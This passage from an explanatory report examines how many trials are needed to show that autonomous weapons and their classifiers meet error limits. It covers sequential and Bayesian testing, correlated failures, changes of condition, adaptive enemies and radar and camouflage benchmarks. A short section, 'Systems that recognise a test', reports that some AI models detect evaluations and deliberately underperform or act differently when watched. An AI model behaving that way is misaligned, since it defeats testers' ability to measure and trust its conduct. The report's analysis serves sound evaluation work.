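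Starting again has a similar effect. If engineers change the software after each failure and then run 2,995 new trials, a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts, even if the changes do nothing. The changes may also make the weapon worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. Officials who see a test with no failures should ask how many earlier versions failed.

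Testers can safely continue after a failure if they fix the rule for doing so in advance. In a sequential test, they check the results after every trial and approve the weapon, reject it or continue testing. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War. Testers choose a bad error rate and a good one, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and track how many times more probable the results are under the good rate than under the bad one. Each clean trial raises this ratio by about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. Testers approve the weapon if the ratio reaches 19 and reject it if the ratio falls to one nineteenth. These limits keep the risk of approving a weapon with the bad rate, and the risk of rejecting one with the good rate, at about 5% or less.

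With these rates, a weapon that never fails passes after about 3,270 trials, 275 more than in the zero-failure test. In return, a single failure adds about 2,560 trials to the number needed instead of leading to rejection. Two failures within about the first 1,840 trials end the test in rejection. A weapon with the good rate needs about 4,150 trials on average, compared with 6,294 for the fixed test with similar risks.

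Sequential testing typically reduces the number of trials needed by about a third. *Physical AI* describes a sequential method for comparing robot-control programs that used up to 32% fewer trials, in tests of 10 to 50 trials.

Sequential tests help much less when the good and bad rates are close together. Wald's theory gives a minimum for the average number of trials, and this minimum roughly quadruples when the gap between two already close rates is halved. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a case where assessors must distinguish a rate of 45% from one of 46%. They would need about 22,942 trials on average, but the test had 40.

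### How much depends on prior belief

More than 5% of approved weapons can exceed the error limit even if each one passed a test at the 95% confidence level. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs for the 2,995-trial test. Ninety have an error rate just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, and ten have a rate of 1 in 10,000. Between four and five of the bad designs will pass, along with about seven of the good ones, so more than a third of the approved weapons will be over the limit. This share depends on how many of the submitted designs were good, which the test cannot measure.

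Bayesian statistics deals with this by including a prior, a statement of how probable each error rate seemed before the test. For error rates, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. They work roughly like the failures and successes in an imaginary earlier test. After *n* trials with *k* failures, *a* becomes *a* + *k* and *b* becomes *b* + *n* − *k*. The expected error rate is then:

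(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

If *a* is 1 and there have been no failures, the probability that the error rate is below *p* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ

Two officials who see the same results may choose different parameters. A sceptic sets both to 1, which treats every error rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a generally conservative starting point, because the expected failure rate begins at one half. An optimist who trusts the developers sets *b* to 2,000.

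| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, before testing | 0.1% | 86% |
| The same belief after 1,000 clean trials | 63% | 95% |
| Clean trials needed to reach 95% | 2,994 | 995 |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the optimist would approve the weapon and the sceptic would not, though both have calculated correctly. They would agree much more closely if the weapon had failed a few times. After ten failures in 10,000 trials, for example, the sceptic would expect an error rate of about 1 in 910 and the optimist about 1 in 1,090.

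The sceptic's answer is almost the same as the 2,995 trials of the standard test. But officials can't avoid the problem by choosing a neutral prior, because there are several candidates. Another common choice sets both parameters to one half and requires only about 1,920 clean trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice when no failure has occurred. They also argue against choosing a pessimistic prior just to be safe, because it can lead to bad decisions later. For example, an army might reject a new weapon because its error rate was exaggerated and keep using an older one that kills more civilians. They recommend using all the available information and stating the remaining uncertainty openly.

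The optimist would still have to justify an 86% belief, and might do so from the manufacturer's record. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and then learns that all *m* of its previous products met their targets. They give the chance that the next product will meet its target as (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Five successes out of five would give 6/7, or about 86%. However, the optimist would first have to show that all five weapons met their targets and that the sixth is similar enough to compare with them. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

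They also show that a short test can add little support to a strong claim. With a prior that favours no particular failure rate, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. In one of their examples, an assessor could conclude after those 1,000 hours that the software had an even chance of running for a million only by having put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by just four percentage points.

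*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that for driverless cars too, confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini mainly argued that nobody could demonstrate the reliability required of some safety-critical software. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Engineers who tested ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. To separate such a computer reliably from one ten times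 worse, they would need to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Developers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli asked whether testers could extrapolate the falling failure rate instead. They fitted a trend to data from six programs. For one, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

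Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the system's estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, while the rare ones that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

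Butler and Finelli identified an exception. If a program receives only one input a day in use, but a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets the one-in-a-billion requirement. This exception is unlikely to cover an autonomous weapon, even one that fires only occasionally, because its classifier may process many images every second and a realistic live trial takes far longer than a tenth of a second. Someone also has to check whether each decision was correct.

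Faster computers have since made enormous numbers of simulated trials possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this eases the statistical problem. They say the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the method for judging the results can be trusted.

They also deny that their work set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although others had cited them for figures such as 1 in 10,000. What testers can show depends on the system, the other evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. This matters for weapons, because a maximum error rate of 1 in 1,000 attacks is far less demanding than the requirements that caused concern in 1993. Testing for it takes about 3,000 attacks, which is expensive but does not take centuries.

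Driverless cars fall between the two cases. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Traffic deaths in the United States came to 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The report assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time with 100 cars |
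|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than 1.09, if no one dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of the true figure | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | about 500 years |

The last row includes enough miles for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles. A larger fleet could drive the required miles in less time, but it would not reduce the number required.

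More common events are much easier to measure. The cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that injuries were no more frequent than the 77 reported per 100 million miles, and the fleet could do that in two months. Weapon testers could similarly count the times a system wrongly flags a person but does not fire. Such errors should be more common than wrongful engagements, so testers could measure their rate with fewer trials. But to estimate the rate of wrongful engagements from that rate, they would need to know how often a wrong flag leads to an attack, which may differ between a test range and a war.

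### Results from 2026

Testers need fewer trials if they can prove that part of a system never fails. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine random testing with a program that checks mathematically whether whole groups of inputs can cause a failure. If the proof covers everything except a share *w* of the inputs that occur in use, testers need only sample from that share. The number of clean trials falls from 3/*p* to:

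3*w* / *p*

Showing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone takes 3 billion runs without a failure. If proofs cover all but one in 1,000 inputs, 3 million such runs are enough, and if they cover all but one in a million, 3,000 are enough.

Suppose a weapon's firing lock provably keeps it from attacking on 99% of missions, and the limit is one wrongful attack in 10,000 missions. Testers would then need about 300 trials without a wrongful attack instead of 30,000, but all 300 would have to come from the remaining 1% of missions. The 1% figure must also be correct. Ray and Thakkar assume that testers know exactly how often each input occurs in use, but an army can only estimate this for a future war.

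The method is a poor fit for the classifier itself, because a learned classifier consists largely of arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions, which Ray and Thakkar's tool could not handle. They excluded 158 of their 601 small benchmark programs for using such numbers or other unsupported features. On the 126 programs they eventually tested, their method gave a tighter result than random testing on 64 and a looser one on 62. It helped most on programs whose failures were rare and concentrated among a few kinds of input, where it needed up to 100 times fewer runs.

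The method also lets testers stop whenever they like, because its confidence bounds remain valid under any stopping rule. It increases the number of runs only by a small factor, so testers have little reason to accept the risks of extending an ordinary test.

Another result makes the requirement stricter after a failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a classifier that decides when a driverless car should intervene for safety. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the classifier meets its design target, and otherwise assumes the worst that the evidence allows. The classifier completes enough clean trials to give 95% confidence that it meets a slightly looser limit, and then makes one mistake. Salako and Muhammad examine how many more clean trials it needs to restore that confidence.

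The number of trials needed depends on whether the assessor distinguishes between types of mistake. In one case, a classifier completed about 900 billion clean trials before failing. An assessor who treated all failures alike would need roughly 10 billion more, while one who counted false positives and misses separately would need about 10 trillion. If the assessor could not rule out that a good classifier never makes the type of mistake it made, no number of clean trials would be enough, because even one such mistake might mean that the classifier was bad.

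These totals describe the worst case, and they are so large because the target was about one failure in 10 billion. The assessor can avoid the impossible case with evidence that even the best comparable classifiers occasionally make both types of mistake. If a weapon's test log recorded only "classification error", an assessor could not tell which type had occurred.

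## Why test trials differ from combat

Counting trials without failure works well for some machines. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, testers put the software that shuts down the reactor through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) explains why the method suits such software. The software resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next, and the right response is easy to determine. The engineers also have a list of the incidents the software must handle.

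Weapon testers have no list of the situations a system would face in a future war. They reuse the same sites and actors across trials, and the system's developers keep changing the software being tested. In combat, the system would also face an enemy who looks for its weaknesses.

### Many trials at the same site

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials in 30 groups of 100, and each group has its own site, actors and weather. If low sun at one site makes the classifier mistake a walking stick for a rifle, the same error will probably occur in many of the 100 trials there, but it may never occur at a site without low sun. The hundredth trial at a site therefore adds much less information than the first.

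Survey researchers have the same problem, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. They correct for it by dividing the number of observations by the design effect, using an expression that Lynn and Gabler attribute to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group. The correlation ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 if the group makes no difference to 1 if every trial in a group ends the same way. With 100 trials per group and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. If none of the 3,000 produces an error, the upper confidence bound is about 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

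This figure is rough. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) shows that the formula can be read as a cautious estimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies from group to group. That model gives a bound of about 0.28% in this example, but the true rate could be higher if the errors are concentrated at a few sites. A weapon that errs in 5.5% of trials at about one site in ten, and never elsewhere, has the same correlation and an overall error rate of about 0.5%. It would still have a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without an error.

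If a test produces no errors, testers have nothing to compare, so they can't tell which pattern is right or what the correlation is. They would have to estimate the correlation from more common events, such as the system wrongly flagging people but not attacking them.

An AI system's results can have a correlation much higher than 0.05 when the cases are close variants of each other. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of test questions about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the whole set was worth about 130 independent questions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), AI models judged the same item ten times, and the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Live trials vary more than repeated questions, so their correlation is probably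 lower. If it did reach 0.9, the 3,000 trials would be worth about 33 independent ones, and the bound would be almost 9%.

More trials at the same sites soon stop helping, because the trials at one site never provide more information than 1/ρ independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.05, that limit is 20 per site, or 600 for 30 sites. Running 10 trials at each of 300 sites would instead give 3,000 trials, equivalent to about 2,070 independent ones, and the bound would be just under 0.15%. Adding 270 sites costs money, but it provides far more information than repeating trials at the first 30.

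### Failures that come in runs

Errors on one mission may also share a cause. A drone that flies into smoke may stay in it for several minutes and misclassify one person after another, or an early mistake may corrupt the software's record of the drone's surroundings.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra parameter, the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. Applied to a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, their model gives these chances of passing the 2,995-trial test:

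| Chance that one failure is followed by another | Chance of no failure in 2,995 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent trials) | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |

The overall error rate is the same in each row. When failures come in longer runs, there are fewer runs, so the test is more likely to miss them all. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic".

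*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes cases in which an assessor who doubts that trial outcomes are independent should eventually lose confidence as a failure-free test continues, and others in which a few failures would be more reassuring than none. A bad system whose failures come in very long runs is almost as likely to get through 10,000 trials without failing as 1,000, so a longer test does little to rule it out. A few isolated failures would be evidence against such a system. These results assume the worst case that the assessor's beliefs allow, and the paper also identifies conditions in which assuming independence does little harm.

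### The unknown mix of scenes

Even 3,000 fully independent trials can put an upper limit on the system's failure rate only for wars with the same mix of scenes as the test. If a tenth of the trials took place in towns and the next war is fought mostly in towns, that limit may be far too low.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, has published both a strong form of this objection and a partial answer to it. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argued that statistical sampling of missions "will not work" for complex autonomous systems. (This is David Sparrow, not the Sparrow who wrote about surrender.) An autonomous system's behaviour depends on what its sensors register, what it has stored in memory, its mission and the actions open to it, and there are far too many combinations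 of these to test them all. Testers could usually draw a random sample instead, but they would need to know how often each combination will occur in use, and they probably don't, even without an enemy. They also can't safely assume that the system will respond similarly to similar scenes, because a small change in the input may produce a large change in behaviour.

They exempt systems that make simple decisions from a few sensor readings, such as a car's anti-lock brakes. Some older defensive weapons may be nearly that simple, but a drone that searches a town for fighters is not.

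A test with no errors sets no limit on errors in real use unless some assumption links the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows this with a short proof that a system's errors might all occur in one kind of scene that is very rare in the test and very common in use. The paper also compared the prompts in two standard chatbot tests with 9,089 questions from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions.

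### Testing each condition separately

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), also from IDA, gives a partial answer. It says testing is meant to find out where a system works well and where it works badly, rather than to produce one verdict for all uses. Testers can report one error rate for open desert by day and another for a town at night without knowing how much of the next war will take place in either. A commander who knows where the fighting is can then look up the rate that applies.

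Testers have to choose the right conditions. Aircraft engineers can test at the edges of an aircraft's permitted speeds and heights and assume it is safe in between, because they understand the aerodynamics. Porter and colleagues warn that nobody can make such assumptions about a system whose reasoning is hidden. In their example, a driverless car is tested only where the edge of the road has a kerb or bank. The car may learn to look for the rise in the ground and pass every test, then drive off a cliff because the ground there does not rise. Similarly, a weapon's classifier might learn that soldiers are the people standing near vehicles, if the actors playing soldiers always stood there.

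Their remedy is to work out what information drives the system's decisions, use that to predict what the system will do in new scenes, and test the predictions. An unexpected success should worry testers as much as an unexpected failure, since both show that the testers have misunderstood the system. Sparrow and colleagues also want testers to look inside the system, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Neither paper gives a way to get a single trustworthy error rate for combat.

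To show separately that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 conditions, testers need 20 times as many error-free trials as for one condition, or 59,900. At 20 trials a day, that would take more than eight years. Each of the 20 bounds would still have its own chance of being wrong, so to be 95% confident that all 20 hold at once, testers would need about 5,990 error-free trials per condition, or about 120,000 altogether. Even a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in every condition, a tenth of the limit, would have only about a 0.25% chance of completing 59,900 trials without an error.

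A less demanding aim is to limit the average error rate over a whole war while allowing for some uncertainty about the mix. Bishop and Povyakalo give a formula for this. For a test with no failures, let *nᵢ* be the number of trials in condition *i* and *pᵢ* the share of real use that takes place in it. The 95% bound on the average error rate is then approximately:

3 × the largest value of *pᵢ*/*nᵢ*

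The bound depends on the condition with the fewest trials relative to its share of use. In one example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five types of event, and one type gets only six tests because it is expected to make up 0.2% of real use.

| Test plan | Bound if the mix is as expected | Worst bound if one type becomes 10 percentage points more common |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tests | 0.1% | 4.0% |
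| 300 more tests of the rare type | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| 300 more tests of every type | about 0.08% | 0.1% |

Increasing testing by 10% removes most of the risk if the extra trials go to the neglected type. The same approach can reduce the number of trials needed across the 20 conditions. If planners are sure that no condition will account for more than a quarter of missions, about 750 failure-free trials in each, or 15,000 altogether, would be enough to show that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But 750 trials only show that the rate in any one condition is below 0.4%, and that limit may be too high for a lawyer who has to approve the weapon for use in towns.

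Both approaches cover only the conditions that someone thought to list. If 2% of missions involve a type of scene that nobody tested, the results can't rule out a wrongful attack in every one of those missions, so the upper bound on the average rate of wrongful attacks per mission is at least 2%. Commanders can reduce this risk by using the weapon only in conditions it was tested in, provided that someone notices when the conditions change.

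### Enemies who adapt

An enemy who learns which scenes confuse a weapon can make those scenes more common. In the example above, if an enemy could make every encounter the rare type, only six of the 3,000 tests would be relevant. Six tests without a failure give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate.

Enemies can also try to fool sensors with disguises, decoys or interference that no tester has seen. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps all at once. If a deception leads one drone to attack a bus, it may work on every drone of that type until the developers fix the flaw. A force of 1,000 such drones could then make many wrongful engagements in one day, even if their average rate over several years was low.

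Porter and colleagues therefore suggest measuring not only errors but also how long an enemy would take to find a new way to exploit the system and how long the developers would take to counter it. Suppose a friendly team playing the enemy finds a new deception every month, and each fix takes three months. The weapon would then almost always have at least one known weakness, whatever its error rate in the original trials.

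Testers can easily overcount the trials that such a team provides. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has carried out one trial. To get a second trial, testers need a different team, or the same procedure run again from the start.

One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a team would fool 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. Its failure to fool a weapon would then be nine times as likely with a strong system as with a weak one. A chatbot would have to pass about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the team would instead fool 85% of strong systems, its failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a strong system, which is weak evidence. These percentages are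 illustrative. Testers would have to find the real ones by trying the team on systems already known to be weak or strong.

### What carries over after an update

How far testers can rely on old trials after a software update depends on what changed. Ignoring them all would be wasteful if only the radio had changed, but relying on them all would be reckless if the developers had retrained the classifier. Engineers have long used an old machine's record to assess its replacement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, notes that they have typically done this for hardware and that software brings extra difficulties.

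*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how test miles driven by one version of a driverless car can count in part toward the next. In its example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that version A has at most a hundredth of human drivers' death rate. Version A then drives 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. When version B replaces it, the distance B must drive to reach the same confidence depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

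The last column of the table applies the same formula to a weapon with a limit of 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that version A has completed about 755 clean trials and that the assessor was 90% confident at the start that version A's error rate was at most 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death (car) | Further clean trials (weapon) |
|---|---|---|
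| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 205 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 1,930 |

At 80% confidence, version B needs more testing than version A did, despite A's good record. The assessor had strong grounds for trusting A before the test, but trusts B only because it resembles A. Beyond a certain point, extending A's record increases the testing B needs. A very long perfect record suggests that A is almost flawless, but it provides no evidence of whether the update made B worse.

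Old trials also lose much of their value when the surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Even if an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

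It is hard to justify 99% confidence that an update to a weapon made nothing worse. This may be possible if the developers changed only one separate component. It is much harder after retraining, which can change a classifier's response to any image.

Developers can get some of the evidence by running both versions on the same stored sensor recordings. Any mistake that only the new version makes must be among the cases where the two disagree, so the new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of disagreements. If the versions agree on all 3,000 of a set of independent and representative recordings, that share is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, and nobody has to label the images. If they disagree more often, people can examine just the disagreements. The comparison works best for single classifications, because on a real mission one different decision may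 send the drone somewhere the recordings don't cover.

### Systems that recognise a test

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that some AI models can detect that they are being evaluated and deliberately perform worse. For a weapon, the danger would be a model that behaved more cautiously in trials than in combat. If it did so whenever a situation looked like a test, the results of all 3,000 trials would reflect the same caution, and running more trials would not reveal how the model behaves in war.

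A classifier that only labels images is unlikely to behave differently because it is being tested, since it doesn't reason about why it is receiving them. A weapon that uses a large language model to plan missions or assign targets could. Test ranges contain many clues that the model could use to recognize a test, including familiar coordinates, scripted radio messages and the absence of real casualties. Testers could remove some of these clues and check whether the model's decisions change.

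## Tests on labelled images and records

A computer can run a classifier on tens of thousands of stored images in the day that a test range needs to stage 20 realistic attacks. Each image must already have a label, which records what it shows. Large labelled collections make up for much of the shortage of live trials, but they test only detection and classification. A wrong label can make a correct classification look like an error, or hide a real error.

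### Keeping the test separate from the training

Developers usually divide a labelled collection into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and run the final version once on the test set. A classifier can memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor guide to its performance on new images. Developers who keep adjusting the classifier to raise its test score create a similar problem by fitting it to the test images.

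Near-copies can also undermine the separation between training and test sets. A one-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames. If developers split the frames at random, most test frames will be almost identical to frames in the training set. Keeping each video, or everything recorded at one site, in a single set is safer.

### Choosing the threshold

Testers can try many thresholds on the same labelled images and plot the share of real targets detected against the false positive rate. Three points on the curve of an imaginary classifier might be:

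| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% |
| Medium | 85% | 0.3% |
| High | 60% | 0.02% |

Developers should choose the threshold on the validation set and then measure both error rates on the test set. If they choose it after seeing the test results, they may pick one that did well by luck.

The right threshold also depends on where the weapon will operate. Suppose a commander wants the weapon to flag a person only if there is at least a 99% chance that the person is a combatant. If half the people in a test set are combatants, a score that is 99 times as common among combatants as among civilians meets that requirement. In a town where one person in 100 is a combatant, the same score gives only a 50% chance, and a score would have to be about 9,800 times as common among combatants to reach 99%.

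### Counting false alarms

A detector searches a whole image and draws a box around anything it classifies as a target. Any patch of ground could produce a false alarm, so testers have no natural count of non-targets to divide the errors by. Instead, they count false alarms per image, per square kilometre or per hour. A detector with one false alarm per 10 square kilometres would produce about 40 in a search of 400 square kilometres. At 30 frames per second, one false alarm per 10,000 video frames is about 11 an hour.

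Many studies instead report precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that the detector finds. Precision depends heavily on how common targets are in the test images. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector with 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 test images, only 444 of which showed no weapon. If each of the other images contained one weapon, the detector found about 1,576 weapons and raised about 95 false alarms, or roughly one per 23 images.

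On a street camera where one image in 10,000 shows a weapon, the same detector would raise about 430 false alarms for every weapon present, and its precision would fall to about 0.2%. The developers add a stricter filter and require a weapon to appear in several frames, which should remove many of these false alarms. But 444 images without weapons are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if none of those images had produced a false alarm, the upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate would be about 0.7% per image.

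Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its mean average precision, which is its precision averaged over different levels of recall and then across types of object. A detection usually counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. The figure is useful for comparing detectors, but a weapon operates at one threshold, and two detectors with the same mean average precision can have very different false alarm rates at that threshold.

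### New places, angles and distances

For decades, the standard test of vehicle recognition from radar images was MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle. Modern classifiers identify about 99% of its test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every image, including the whole vehicle, and trained a classifier on the rest. The classifier still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, because the ground around each type was similar in the training and test images.

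A newer Chinese collection has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, tested how well classifiers cope when the test images differ from the training images in one respect. These are the results for a model that had already learned from about 180,000 other radar images:

| What changes between training and test | Test images | Accuracy |
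|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 29,284 | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,763 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 73,014 | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the view | 73,014 | 39.9% |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 78,739 | 26.4% |
| Scene | 77,791 | 19.5% |

Guessing would give 2.5%. The polarisation and steepness tests used the same number of training images, so the gap between them is not due to a shortage of data. The aircraft flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, so these results do not cover bad weather.

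Shaya repeated the change-of-scene test with another model, trained on 19,584 images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The model identified 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from factories, streets and woodland. Blacking out the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A version shown only the background scored 75.6% in the familiar scenes and 6.9% in the new ones.

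The study shows that a classifier can score almost 97% on held-out images and have learned much less about vehicles than that score suggests. The figures don't mean that a weapon would attack the wrong vehicle three times in four, because the model had to tell 40 civilian vehicles apart, and confusing two makes of van is harmless if the weapon attacks neither. Training on more varied scenes would probably also reduce the errors.

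Shaya also tested what happens when only a few types of vehicle lack training images from the test angle. When the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away for every type, the model correctly identified 22.4% of images. When only a few types had this gap, accuracy on those types fell to 9.0%, and the model mostly mistook them for types it had seen from the test angle. A weapon's classifier might similarly mistake an unfamiliar civilian truck for a military one it knows well. The experiment did not measure this, because all of Shaya's vehicles were civilian.

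Distance can matter as much as angle. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal images of two military vehicles, an SUV and a pickup, taken from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. Its mean average precision was 99.6% on 2,304 held-out images from those distances and 37.7% on 2,880 images from 3 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, about half of its detections were wrong, as were 72% of those it labelled as pickups. A vehicle looks only about a sixth smaller at 3 kilometres than at 2.5, so near-copies of the held-out images in the training set may account for part of the 99.6%.

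### Camouflage and footage from Ukraine

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how camouflage affected a detector trained on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its mean average precision was 86.6% on 190 photographs of plain vehicles and 56.8% on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*). The score was lowest for foliage camouflage, at 54.1%. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, so the detector's main difficulty was identifying the vehicle's type.

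When Stein and colleagues added artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9%, while the score on plain vehicles hardly changed, at 87.7%. Testing both detectors only on plain vehicles would have shown little difference between them.

Another TNO team, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), tested a general-purpose image model on vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports accuracies of 81%, 45% and 88%, and attributes the variation to video quality. The team had not trained the model for this task, so a purpose-built classifier might do better. The 289 test images came from only three videos, too few to estimate accuracy across a whole war.

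Results for people are scarcer. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway, some filmed in rain or snow. The frames contained 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The detectors had been trained only on civilian images, and the best reached an average precision of nearly 30%. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved their results on frames filmed from the air but worsened them on frames filmed from the ground.

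The labels in that study distinguish only people from vehicles, so a detector could get a perfect score without being able to tell a soldier from a civilian or a tank from a family car. Armies can train their own classifiers on secret images, so none of these results is an estimate of how a particular weapon would perform. The results give more support for testing each new condition than for concluding that recognition will always fail in it.

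### SKYNET

The people who collected the radar images could label each vehicle correctly because they had parked it there. People are much harder to label correctly, especially as members of a secret organisation. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 2012 slides in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The software looked for people who travelled and used their phones as known couriers did, and scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan.

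The NSA knew of seven phones used by couriers. Analysts set one aside, trained the software on the remaining six and a sample of other phones, then checked whether it could find the one they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a target.

At a threshold where the software missed half the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then took phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and added those with "interesting" travel patterns to the training examples. This reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%.

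| Training examples | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | about 99,000 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | about 4,400 |

If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the better version would find about 50 of them and flag 4,400 other people, so nearly 99% of its flags would be wrong. The figure of 4,400 is uncertain because it is based on only eight false positives among 100,000 phones (0.008%). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,900 to 8,700.

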